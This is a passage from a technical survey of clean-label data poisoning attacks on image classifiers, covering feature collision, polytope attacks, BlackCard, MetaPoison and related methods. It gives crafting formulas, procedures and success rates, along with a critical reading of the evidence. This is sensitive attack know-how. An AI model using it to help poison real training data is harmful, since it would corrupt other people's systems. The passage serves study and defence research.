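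Shafahi and colleagues minimise this sum with forward-backward splitting, a method that handles the two terms in alternating steps. Starting from the base image, each round begins with a forward step, an ordinary gradient step of size $\lambda$ that brings the features closer to the target's:

$$\hat x_i=x_{i-1}-\lambda\,\nabla_x\|\phi(x_{i-1})-\phi(x_t)\|^2$$

The backward step then pulls the picture part of the way back to the base image:

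$$x_i=\frac{\hat x_i+\lambda\beta\,x_b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

This is a weighted average of the current image and the base image. With $\lambda\beta=0.1$, for example, each backward step undoes about 9% of the accumulated change.

*A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation* (Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk, 2014) explains the general method behind the backward step. For a term $g$, the backward step from a point $\hat x$ finds the $x$ that minimises $\lambda g(x)+\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|^2$, which lowers $g$ while keeping $x$ close to $\hat x$. Substituting $g(x)=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|x-x_b\|^2$ and setting the derivative to zero gives the weighted average above. Shafahi and colleagues print the objective with $\beta$ rather than $\beta/2$, a slip that only changes the scale of $\beta$. The method's guarantee of reaching the minimum applies to convex functions, where every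 local minimum is a global one. The feature distance in a deep network is not convex, so the evidence that the method works here comes from experiments.

In the dog-and-fish experiment, the algorithm ran for at most 1,000 rounds and stopped early once the poison's features were within 3 units of the target's, which was the smallest distance between any two training images. Shafahi and colleagues divided $\beta$ by the square of the base image's dimension, making it smaller for larger images. The attack worked with any base image, but high-resolution ones needed fewer rounds.

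Unlike the influence-function attack, this one does not depend on the victim's other training images, and the attacker can craft the poison without retraining a model.

### Why one poison can be enough

With two classes, the final layer computes a score $s(x)=v\cdot\phi(x)+c$, where $v$ holds one weight per feature and $c$ is a constant. A positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "fish". If the poison and the target have exactly the same features, they have the same score for any $v$ and $c$. Any final layer that labels the poison a dog therefore also labels the target a dog, regardless of the other training images or how the victim trains.

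An exact match is more than the attacker needs. The scores of two images can differ by at most $\|v\|$ times the distance between their features, so the target also becomes a dog whenever

$$\|\phi(x_p)-\phi(x_t)\|<\frac{s(x_p)}{\|v\|}$$

where $x_p$ is the poison. The right-hand side is the poison's margin, its distance from the boundary after training. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, state the same condition and illustrate what happens when it fails. In their two-dimensional drawing, two poisons lie closer to the target than any other training point does, yet the boundary still leaves the target in its correct class.

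The attack works only if the features are close enough and the final layer learns the poison's label. Shafahi and colleagues explain the second condition by comparing the number of training images with the number of weights. Requiring a particular score for each of the 1,801 images in the poisoned training set gives 1,801 linear equations, and the final layer has 2,048 weights to separate the two classes. With more unknowns than equations, there is normally a solution for any set of scores, including a positive one for the poison. They say this holds as long as no image occurs twice, but it strictly requires that no feature vector be a weighted sum of the others, which is a stronger condition. In practice, the final layer did fit the data, classifying every training image correctly with a loss below 0.00001 after 100 passes.

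For example, suppose a toy extractor outputs three features. The clean training set has one dog with features (1, 0, 0) and one fish with features (0, 1, 0), and training finds the smallest weights that give dogs a score of +1 and fish a score of −1, with no constant term. The clean weights are (1, −1, 0). The target is a fish with features (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), and the attacker adds a poison that looks like a dog but has the same features as the target. The weights must now also give those features a score of +1. The clean images fix the first two weights, so the third must satisfy $0.2-0.8+0.5\,v_3=1$, and the new weights are (1, −1, 3.2).

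| Image | Features | Score without the poison | Score with the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog (training) | (1, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Clean fish (training) | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Poison, labelled dog (training) | (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) | −0.6 | +1 |
| Target fish (test) | (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) | −0.6 | +1 |
| Another fish (test) | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The target changes class and the other images keep their scores because the final layer uses the third feature to fit the poison, and that feature is the same in all the clean images. Near-misses behave as the margin condition predicts. If the poison's third feature were 0.6, the target would score +0.73 and still be classified as a dog, but at 1.5 it would score −0.07 and still be classified as a fish.

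Adding one more clean fish, with features (0.3, 0.7, 0.5), breaks the attack's guarantee. Its features minus the poison's are (0.1, −0.1, 0), so it scores lower than the poison only if the first weight is smaller than the second. Classifying the original dog and fish correctly requires the first weight to be larger. The final layer therefore gets at least one of the four labels wrong, whatever its weights and added constant, and that label may be the poison's.

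### The dog-and-fish experiment

Shafahi and colleagues took 1,099 test images, 698 of dogs and 401 of fish, after removing any that also appeared in the training set. They ran the attack once with each image as the target. In each run, they crafted one poison from a test image of the other class, added it to the 1,800 clean photographs, and trained the final layer from random weights for 100 passes.

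All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The poisoned classifiers gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%, so the targets ended up far from the decision boundary. The total seems to include five or six images that the clean classifier already got wrong, too few to affect the result. Overall accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst. The average fall is about two images out of 1,099, including the target.

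Shafahi and colleagues measured the angle between the final layer's weights when trained with and without the poison. The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, a large change for one image in 1,801. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the boundary must have turned mostly in directions where ordinary photographs do not vary, as it does in the toy example. Most of the rotation happened during the first pass through the data, which suggests that training for less time would not be enough to prevent the attack.

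The comparison with Koh and Liang's 57% needs some care, because feature collision adds an image, while their influence-function attack alters an existing one under a very tight limit. Shafahi and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the penalty on pixel changes with a hard limit of 2 levels out of 255, and the success rate stayed at 100%. If they read Koh and Liang's limit correctly, a looser limit does not explain the difference. Feature collision has an advantage because it puts the poison's features next to the target's, so learning the poison almost forces the mistake. The influence-function attack is less direct, since the altered image shifts the model's weights, which then changes the target's score.

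Shafahi and colleagues then added 900 photographs of cats to make a three-class problem. They attacked 100 randomly chosen targets and again succeeded every time, while the classifier labelled 96.4% of clean test images correctly. They argue that extra classes can help the attacker, because the final layer now has 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights for 2,700 clean images. This comparison is too generous because it counts one equation per image, while a correct three-way classification requires the right class to outscore two others. Also, 2,701 feature vectors with 2,048 entries each cannot all be independent, so a perfect fit was no longer guaranteed, although the final layer still fitted the training images. The counting condition is therefore sufficient for the attack but not necessary, and the attack can still work when the victim has somewhat more images than features.

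### Larger training sets and other extractors

Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning, and they attribute theirs to having more weights than training examples. Other conditions also favored the attacker. Dogs and fish are easy to tell apart, the extractor had been trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the photographs, and the attacker had exact copies of the extractor and the target image.

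Developers still train final layers on frozen features, but often with more data. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) does so with four sizes of the DINOv3 extractor, on tasks with 1,000 to 75,800 training images and 37 to 196 classes. From the figures in the paper, these extractors return roughly 380 to 1,280 features per image. The smallest task would come close to meeting the counting condition with the larger extractors. The largest task has about 60 images per feature even with the biggest extractor, and the dog-and-fish experiment doesn't show whether one poison would be enough there. With so many clean images, the final layer may leave the poison misclassified. The attacker could add more poisons, as *SAGE* does when it tests its defence against feature collision with 500 poisons for CIFAR-10, again assuming that the attacker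 knows the extractor.

A more basic obstacle is that the attacker may not know the victim's feature extractor. The argument that one poison can be enough holds for the extractor used to craft it, but Zhu and colleagues point out that two images whose features are close in one network may be far apart in another. They designed their attack for victims whose network the attacker does not know, and it surrounds the target with several poisons instead of matching its features. Schwarzschild and colleagues later obtained much lower success rates for feature collision under common test conditions, even when the attacker knew the extractor.

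The argument still applies wherever a system makes decisions from fixed features. For example, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, used feature collision against the frozen image encoders in models that score generated pictures. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, give conditions under which one poison is provably enough to plant a backdoor in simple models.

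### Retraining every layer

The argument that one poison is enough fails if training changes the feature extractor. The poison and the target have the same features under the original weights, but they are different images, so a network that can adjust every layer can learn to tell them apart.

Shafahi and colleagues tested a single poison on a small version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, pretrained on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned the whole network for ten passes through the data at a low learning rate. The target was an image of an aeroplane, and the poison was an image of a frog, altered over 12,000 rounds. Before retraining, the two images overlapped in feature space. Retraining hardly moved the final decision boundary, but it moved the poison back among the frogs while the target stayed among the aeroplanes, and the attack failed.

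They conclude that training corrected the flaws in the network's early layers that the poison had exploited. The poison resembles an adversarial example, since it is a frog altered so that the clean network classifies it as an aeroplane. Training on adversarial examples with their correct labels is a standard way to make networks resist them, so the victim's training counteracts the attack. The measurements support most of this explanation. If the features moved and the boundary did not, the important changes were before the final layer, although the published plots do not establish that they were in the earliest layers.

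To stop the network from separating the poison and the target, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it:

$$x_b\leftarrow\gamma\,x_t+(1-\gamma)\,x_b$$

Watermarking blends a faint copy of the target image into each poison, at an opacity $\gamma$ of 20% or 30%. The attack also used many poisons, each made from a different base image. To resist it, the network would have to learn features that distinguish the target from all of these poisons, although each contains part of the target. In the successful attacks it did not, and training moved the target towards the base class along with the poisons. The decision boundary again turned by only a fraction of a degree, so the attack worked by moving the target across the boundary, rather than by moving the boundary as it does when the feature extractor is frozen.

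The success rate rose steadily with the number of poisons. With 50 poisons at 30% opacity, about 60% of attempts to have a bird labelled as a dog succeeded, and the rate was lower at 20% opacity. In a second experiment, with aeroplanes as targets and frogs as the base class, 50 poisons succeeded against 53% of randomly chosen targets. Shafahi and colleagues then attacked the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence, and succeeded against 70% of them. They describe these images as outliers, which are easier to move across the boundary because they lie far from the rest of their class.

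Outliers are plausibly easier targets, but the evidence is weak. Each success rate for random targets comes from 30 attempts, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points. The success rate for outliers comes from 50 attempts and is 17 points higher. That difference is about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

The poisons were also more visible than in the frozen case. Shafahi and colleagues consider a 30% overlay hard to recognise in many of these small images, especially for a reviewer who does not know the target, but they acknowledge that frogs made for aeroplane targets do not always look clean. The bird-and-dog poisons looked better. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the target more naturally, for example by placing the aeroplane in the background of a frog picture or putting one person into group photographs labelled with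 another person's name.

In an ablation study with 50 poisons, the researchers removed one component of the method at a time. The full method succeeded, but it failed without the feature collision, without the overlay, and when all the poisons came from one base image. They explain the last failure as ordinary adversarial training, which strengthens the network. They conclude that the collision, the overlay and varied base images are all required. However, the study reports no success rates and follows only one target, an aeroplane to which the clean network gave a probability of about 70%. It therefore shows that each component made the difference for that image, but not how much each contributes in general.

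Schwarzschild and colleagues also point out that the victim's network had already learned from all of CIFAR-10 and was retrained on the same images, with the poisons added only for the last few passes. Someone adapting a pretrained network to a new task would normally use images it has not been trained on. The network was also weak by later standards, with a clean accuracy of 74.5%. The 60% figure is good evidence that retraining every layer does not by itself prevent the attack, but it does not reliably indicate how often the attack would succeed against a stronger network learning a new task.

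## Experiments in which the attacker does not know the network

A black-box attacker has only substitute networks, so the poisons must also work on a network that differs from them. The two main attacks designed for this, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope, surround the target in feature space with several poisons.

### Why collisions fail on other networks

The attacker uses the weights of a substitute network to compute the pixel changes that turn a photograph of a ship into a poison. In another network the same changes have a different effect, and the poison's features may be close to those of other ships and far from the target's. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a problem of generalisation, in which the poison fits the substitute network but not a network that wasn't used to make it.

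An obvious remedy is to craft poisons that collide with the target on many substitutes at once. With $m$ substitute extractors $\phi^{(i)}$ and $k$ poisons $x_j$, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_j)-\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

The denominator stops networks with large feature values from dominating the sum. However, every poison now has to match hundreds or thousands of numbers in every network, and the optimiser often achieves this by adding visible parts of the target to the poison image. When Zhu and colleagues tried to get a fish labelled as a hook, a fish's tail appeared in one photograph of a hook and almost a whole fish in another, which a human reviewer would probably notice.

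### Surrounding the target

Convex Polytope only requires the target to lie inside the poisons' convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of their features with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so the poisons may lie far from the target.

Because the final layer is linear, the score of an average is the average of the scores. If every poison has a positive score for the base class, so does every point in the hull. With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to the difference between the base class's score and every other class's score. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse. If the target is outside the hull, some flat boundary separates it from all the poisons, so a classifier can label the poisons as the base class and still label the target correctly.

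Suppose an extractor outputs two features, and three poisons have features (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Training produces the score $s=5-f_1-f_2$, which is +5, +1 and +1 for the three poisons. The table shows the target's score at four possible positions.

| Target's position | Features | Weights on the three poisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the hull | (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | +3 |
| Centre of the hull | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | +2.33 |
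| Edge of the hull | (2, 2) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |
| Outside the hull | (2.6, 2.6) | −0.3, 0.65, 0.65 (not allowed) | −0.2 |

In the first row, the score is 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 3. Any other linear classifier that gives all three poisons a positive score also gives this target a positive score, although the nearest poison is 1.4 units away. In the last row, one weight is negative, so this guarantee does not apply.

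To craft the poisons, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\{x_j\},\{c^{(i)}\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)-\sum_{j}c^{(i)}_j\,\phi^{(i)}(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

where the weights $c^{(i)}_j$ are non-negative and add up to 1 for each network, and no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The weights can differ between networks, so the target can sit in a different part of the hull in each. Each round of the algorithm finds the best weights for the current images, moves the pixels one gradient step, and trims any change that exceeds the limit.

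Zhu and colleagues added two techniques to help the poisons transfer. They left dropout on while crafting the poisons. Dropout switches off random neurons, so each round used a slightly different network without using more memory. For victims who retrain every layer, they also required the poisons to surround the target in the features of several intermediate layers, because the final features change during training.

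### How well Convex Polytope transfers

Zhu and colleagues trained both the victim networks and the substitute networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then trained the victims' final layer on another 500 images, 50 per class. Five of the 500 were poisons made from ship images, and 50 frog images each served as the target. The attack could change each pixel of a poison by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about 25 levels out of 255, three times the common limit of 8.

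The 18 substitute networks covered six designs, each trained with three dropout rates. Six of the eight victims had the same designs as the substitutes but different weights, a setting known as grey-box. The other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, had designs that none of the substitutes had. Feature collision on all the substitutes at once had a success rate of at most 50% against every victim. Convex Polytope's success rate was close to or above 50% against most victims.

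When the victims retrained every layer, poisons that surrounded the target only in the final features almost never worked. Poisons that surrounded the target in several layers succeeded more than 60% of the time against each of the four designs that the attacker had used as substitutes, but they mostly failed against GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from those four.

### Keeping the target near the centre

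*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) identified a weakness in this method. Once the target is just inside the hull, Convex Polytope's objective is zero and nothing moves the target further in, so it tends to stay near the edge, where a small difference between the substitute and victim networks can push it out. In the numerical example, suppose the victim's network raises both of the target's features by 0.6. A target at the edge moves to (2.6, 2.6) and escapes with a score of −0.2, while one at the centre moves to (1.93, 1.93) and still scores +1.13.

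Bullseye Polytope fixes every weight at $1/k$, so the average of the poisons' features has to match the target's features. This is also much faster, because most of Convex Polytope's computing time goes into finding the weights. Crafting five poisons against a frozen extractor took 1,002 minutes with Convex Polytope and 47 with Bullseye Polytope.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested nine other sets of fixed weights to check whether fixing the weights helps because of centring. Success rates were generally higher the more equal the weights were, especially against unfamiliar network designs, which supports the centring explanation. They also correct Zhu and colleagues' description of equal weights as equivalent to feature collision. Feature collision pulls each poison onto the target separately, whereas equal weights constrain only the poisons' average.

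The main reported gain over Convex Polytope is 26.75 percentage points, when the victim retrains every layer. The paper writes this as 26.75%, just as it writes the difference between success rates of 57.75% and 51.25% as 6.5%. With 50 targets and eight victims, there were 400 attempts, so the gain amounts to 107 more successful attempts.

That gain came from a variant that averages each poison's features over three random dropout draws in every round. The plain version gained 18.25 points. Aghakhani and colleagues stopped both attacks after 1,500 rounds, whereas Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 4,000, so the slower method might have narrowed the gap with more rounds. With a frozen feature extractor, the three-draw variant's advantage was smaller, averaging 7.44 points over the whole run.

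### Why the attacks still fail about half the time

The hull argument assumes that the classifier labels every poison as the base class. In these experiments, however, victim networks trained with five Bullseye poisons classified only 84% of the poisons that way. Aghakhani and colleagues traced most failures to clean frog images in the training data that lay close to the target and led the networks to classify both the target and some of the poisons as frogs.

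Adding poisons helps more than allowing larger pixel changes. In shorter runs of 800 rounds, the success rate was 28% with three poisons, 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten. With five poisons, raising the pixel limit from 0.03 to 0.1 increased the success rate from 33% to 42.5%, and raising the limit further to 0.3 added less than one percentage point.

The success rate also depends on the choice of classes. Aghakhani and colleagues tried the three-draw variant on all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets each. The average success rate was 40.8%, compared with 47.25% in the usual test of 50 frogs labelled as ships. Only 59 of 360 attempts succeeded when aeroplane was the base class. The frog-to-ship pair had the highest success rate, with 35 successes in 40 attempts, but its much lower rate over 50 frogs shows that five targets give a poor estimate of a pair's success rate.

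### Targeting an object instead of one photograph

An attacker rarely knows which photograph the victim's system will classify. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore made a version of Bullseye Polytope that targets a physical object. The attacker takes several photographs of the object and makes poisons whose average features match the average features of those photographs.

One experiment used 14 cars photographed from all sides, with frog as the base class. With five photographs per car, taken 72 degrees apart, and five poisons, the attack got 49.56% of unseen photographs of the same cars labelled as frogs when the extractor was frozen. This was over 16 percentage points more than with one photograph. The objective puts only the average of the photographs at the centre of the hull, so views that differ a lot from the average may still fall outside the hull.

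### BlackCard

Guo and Liu (2020), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, proposed an attack called BlackCard that needs a single substitute. The attacker must know the victim's task and its list of labels, but not its network or training images. The attacker first trains the substitute further with the target $t$ mislabelled as the base class, and then alters a base image $b$ to minimise

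$$\|x-b\|^2+\alpha\Big(|f(x)-1|^2-\|\phi(x)-\phi(b)\|^2+\|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|^2\Big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the mislabelled substitute gives to the base class, and $\phi$ is the original substitute's feature extractor. The last two terms move the poison's features away from the base image's and towards the target's. The attack penalises visible changes but sets no fixed limit on them.

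One poison succeeded in 98–100% of attempts on five of six tasks, including traffic signs and faces, but in only 10.4% on CIFAR-10. With several poisons, the rate was 100% on all six. However, the target in these tests was a plain black card, which belongs to none of the classes. Unlike the frog images on which Bullseye Polytope failed, the card probably has few clean images near it in feature space to keep its classification from changing. Guo and Liu show other targets, such as a red card, only as examples.

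BlackCard also works best when the substitute is no more accurate than the victim. On CIFAR-10, poisons from a substitute with 74% accuracy made a 92%-accurate victim misclassify the card with 98% confidence. When the two networks swapped roles, the confidence was 0.15%. Guo and Liu suggest that a weaker victim cannot extract the features the poison depends on. They expect victims to choose the best model available, but an attacker can't be sure of that.

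The table compares the attacks. Its rates come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Attack | Poisons | Pixel limit (0–1 scale) | Victims | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision on 18 substitutes | 5 of 500 images | 0.1 | Eight CIFAR-10 networks, frozen extractor | At most 50% on any victim |
| Convex Polytope | 5 of 500 | 0.1 | Same eight, frozen | Near or above 50% on most; average 37.25% after 800 rounds |
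| Convex Polytope, several layers | 5 of 500 | 0.1 | CIFAR-10 networks, all layers retrained | Above 60% on four designs used as substitutes; low on GoogLeNet |
| Bullseye Polytope | 5 of 500 | 0.1 | Same eight, frozen | Average 42.5% after 800 rounds |
| Bullseye Polytope | 10 | 0.1 | Same eight, frozen | Average 57.75% after 800 rounds (Convex Polytope: 51.25%) |
| Bullseye Polytope, three draws, several layers | 5 of 500 | 0.1 | Eight CIFAR-10 networks, all layers retrained | 26.75 points above Convex Polytope |
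| Bullseye Polytope, five photographs | 5 | 0.1 | CIFAR-10 networks, frozen | 49.56% of unseen photographs |
| BlackCard | 1 | None fixed | A different design from the substitute, six tasks | 98–100% on five tasks, 10.4% on CIFAR-10 |
| BlackCard | Several | None fixed | Same six tasks | 100% |

### How closely the substitutes resemble the victim

The polytope experiments show that an attacker can succeed about half the time without the victim's weights, but they are less informative about an attacker who knows nothing about the victim. In the main tests, the victim and substitute networks had been trained on the same 48,000 images, the victims' feature extractors had already learned to tell frogs from ships, and most victims had the same design as some of the substitutes. Zhu and colleagues also tuned the victims' training to overfit the 500 images, arguing that developers usually train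 this way.

Knowing the victim's training data seems to matter a great deal. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the substitutes and victims on separate halves of the images, the success rates of both polytope attacks fell to 20–25%, and Bullseye Polytope lost nearly all its advantage over the other. Both halves still came from CIFAR-10 and had the same ten classes.

The number of substitutes probably also matters. Aghakhani and colleagues tested Bullseye poisons that Schwarzschild and colleagues had crafted on a single ResNet-18. The poisons succeeded 85% of the time on that network, 10% on a ResNet-18 with different weights, and 6–9% on four other designs. They also had to stay within the tighter limit of 8/255, so the use of a single network may not be the only reason for the low rates.

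### Pretrained encoders in current use

Developers now often build classifiers on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or on the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. There appears to be no published test of either polytope attack on a classifier that uses frozen features from such an encoder. *SAGE*, from October 2026, still tests its defence against Bullseye Polytope on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

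Recent studies of poisoning and CLIP tend to address pretraining, where the danger is a corrupted encoder. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) attacks CLIP at this stage, and *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) defends it. A polytope attack instead leaves the encoder intact and corrupts the classifier that someone builds on it. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) does consider poisons in the later training data, but they plant backdoors, and the encoders are ResNet-18 by default. The classifier in that paper is a small three-layer network whose boundaries can curve, so the hull argument doesn't hold.

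More recently, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, used a substitute network to attack deep hashing, in which a network converts images into short binary codes so that a search engine can find similar ones quickly. The attacker queries the search engine, trains the substitute on the images it returns, and crafts poisons by gradient matching. The researchers report success rates above 70%, but the victim trains its hashing network on the poisoned data, so the result doesn't apply directly to frozen encoders.

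There are still reasons to expect the vulnerability to persist. The hull argument holds for a linear classifier on any fixed features, and Duan and colleagues have used feature collision against frozen encoders. An attacker who guesses which public encoder a developer downloaded would not need substitutes. It is not known whether poisons with barely visible changes can surround a target in a large modern encoder's feature space, or whether the final layer would still learn the poisons' labels among many clean images.

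## Experiments on networks trained from scratch

When a developer trains every layer from random weights, the attacker has no pretrained feature extractor to exploit. The attacker must influence the training itself, and so faces the two-level problem again. Researchers have handled this problem in four ways, each suited to larger networks than the one before. The first two work on simple classifiers but have had little effect on deep networks. The other two, MetaPoison and gradient matching, can make a deep network misclassify a target image by poisoning about 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

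### Differentiating the optimality conditions

Some models are simple enough for training to find the exact minimum of the training loss. The gradient is zero there, and from this optimality condition the attacker can calculate, as Koh and Liang did with influence functions, how far the trained weights $\hat w$ move when a poison $x$ changes slightly:

$$\frac{d\hat w}{dx}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_w L$$

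where $L$ is the training loss and $H$ its Hessian. Combining this with the gradient of the attacker's loss $A$ shows how to change the poison's pixels.

For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$, three clean examples that each add $\tfrac12w^2$ to the loss, and one poison $x$ that adds $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$. The gradient is $4w-x$, so training ends at $w=x/4$. The Hessian is 4, and the formula correctly predicts that the weight moves by 0.25 for each unit change in $x$.

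Biggio and colleagues applied this idea to support vector machines, whose optimality conditions divide the training points into those exactly on the margin, those that violate it and those safely beyond it. As long as no point changes group, the points on the margin must stay there when the poison moves, so the attacker only needs to solve a small system of linear equations, one for each point on the margin and one for the constant term. Biggio and colleagues moved the poison in small steps because a large move could shift points between groups. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) extended the approach to a broad family of models that includes logistic and linear regression.

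Deep networks are too large for this method. With $p$ weights, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. For a small digit-recognition network with 450,000 weights, the Hessian would have about 200 billion entries and take up 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. Attackers can avoid storing the matrix by solving an equivalent system iteratively, but the formula still assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, and deep networks often don't reach one.

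### Back-gradient optimisation

In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) no longer assumed that training reaches an exact minimum. They treated training as a fixed number of gradient steps, $T$, and differentiated through those steps. In the one-weight example, a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at zero give $w=0.1x$ after one step, $0.16x$ after two and about $0.248x$ after ten. The derivative therefore approaches the exact value of 0.25, and computing it doesn't require inverting a Hessian.

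The usual way to differentiate through a long calculation is to store every intermediate result and work backwards. For a large network, that would mean storing a copy of all the weights for every training step. Back-gradient optimisation keeps only the final weights and recovers the earlier ones by running training in reverse. It begins with the gradient of the attacker's loss at the final weights, $d_w=\nabla_wA$, and with $d_x=0$. For each training step, starting from the last, it makes three updates:

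$$d_x\leftarrow d_x-\eta\,d_w\nabla_x\nabla_wL,\qquad d_w\leftarrow d_w-\eta\,d_w\nabla_w^2L,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta\nabla_wL$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first update adds the poison's direct effect on that step, the second backpropagates the attacker's gradient through the step, and the third undoes the step. As printed, the third is only approximate, because it uses the gradient at the later weights, while training used the gradient at the earlier ones. Computing time is proportional to $T$, which was between 60 and 200 where reported.

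The method worked well on small models. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data could raise the error rate of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. Muñoz-González and colleagues also used the method against a chosen class, training logistic regression on 1,000 handwritten digits and trying to have 8s labelled as 3s. With up to 40 poisons, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while the error rate on 3s rose slightly. About 100 of the 1,000 digits are 8s, so 40 poisons is also a large number relative to the size of the class. The attacker chose the poisons' labels, so the attack was not clean-label.

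Muñoz-González and colleagues had much less success against a deep network. They trained the 450,000-weight network on 1,000 images of three digits, with 10 poisons added, and repeated the experiment on five random splits of the data. The error rate rose slightly, but not significantly. The same attack on logistic regression raised the error rate from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to 2.1%. Poisons crafted on logistic regression had no effect on the deep network. The researchers call this a proof of concept and suggest that deep networks may be more resistant to very small numbers of poisons. However, they were trying to raise the overall error rate, which is harder to do with ten poisons than changing the label the network gives to one image.

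### MetaPoison

*MetaPoison* returned to the problem with a single target image and clean-label poisons. The attack differentiates through only two training steps, but does so for 24 substitute networks at different stages of training. To craft the poisons, the attacker

1. trains the substitutes from different random weights, stopping each after a different number of passes through the data;
2. copies each substitute, trains the copy for two steps on the poisoned data, and measures the attacker's loss on the target image;
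3. averages the 24 losses, computes how the average depends on the poisons' pixels, and changes the pixels to lower it, trimming any change that exceeds the limits;
4. trains each original substitute for one more pass, and restarts from new random weights any that have reached the end of their schedule.

The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 sixty times. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255 and may also shift the colours of the whole image slightly.

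The researchers looked only two steps ahead, although a training run lasts tens of thousands of steps. They argue that the first few steps already capture most of the gradient (64% of it in the one-weight example), while numerical errors build up with every further step. A long calculation would also follow one particular training run, and the victim's run will differ from it. When they used a single substitute network, the poisons worked on that network at that stage of training but failed on new ones.

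Each training step on the poisoned data moves the network only slightly towards misclassifying the target. In one crafting run in the *MetaPoison* preprint, the attacker's loss, measured after two such steps, fell from about 9 to about 4 and then levelled off. Misclassification requires a loss below zero, so two steps were not enough, on average, to change the target's label. Networks trained on these poisons for the full schedule did misclassify the target, because the small changes added up over many steps. The poisons kept getting more effective after the crafting loss had levelled off, so an attacker cannot tell from that loss how well they will work.

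In the main experiment, the researchers chose ten targets for each pair of classes, crafted 500 poisons (1% of CIFAR-10) for each target, and trained six victim networks on each set of poisons. MetaPoison succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the network design and on whether the aim was to have birds labelled as dogs or aeroplanes labelled as frogs. Poisons made by feature collision never succeeded in the bird-and-dog test. Cutting the number of poisons from 500 to 50 removed most of MetaPoison's success, but the attack still sometimes worked with five, and occasionally with one altered dog against a ResNet20 network. Unpoisoned networks also misclassified some of the target birds, so a few successes with a single poison are weak evidence that the attack works. Success also fell when the attacker used more than 2,500 poisons, perhaps because so many fitted the substitutes' training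 runs too closely.

With a moderate number of poisons, the attack's success depends heavily on chance in training. For one target bird, the researchers trained 72 ResNet20 networks with no poisons, 72 with 250 and 72 with 2,500. All the clean networks labelled the bird correctly and all those trained with 2,500 poisons labelled it a dog, but with 250 poisons the result varied from run to run. The training and validation accuracy curves looked the same at all three levels, so the victim could not have detected the attack from them.

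Poisons crafted on one network design also worked on others, but unevenly. Those crafted on ResNet20 succeeded 72% of the time on a small convolutional network and 85% on VGG13, while those crafted on VGG13 succeeded only 26% of the time on ResNet20. By default, the victim networks trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting and flipping training images. Augmentation lowered the success rate on the small network from 95% to 76%.

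The researchers also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on a customer's data and hides the network and training method. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons crafted on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 250 poisons, the success rate was just above 15%. The attack can therefore work on a system the attacker knows almost nothing about, but the rate is very uncertain because 15% of 20 models is only three.

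Because MetaPoison works directly from the attacker's loss, it can also be used for attacks that feature collision cannot perform. In one test, the researchers altered all 5,000 training images of the target's own class so that the network would no longer recognise the target. Someone might alter photographs of themselves in the same way to evade a recognition system. The attack worked on 100% of birds and 95% of aeroplanes, counting any wrong label as a success.

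### Gradient matching

MetaPoison takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to keep training networks while crafting the poisons. *Witches' Brew* introduced gradient matching, which needs only one network already trained on clean data.

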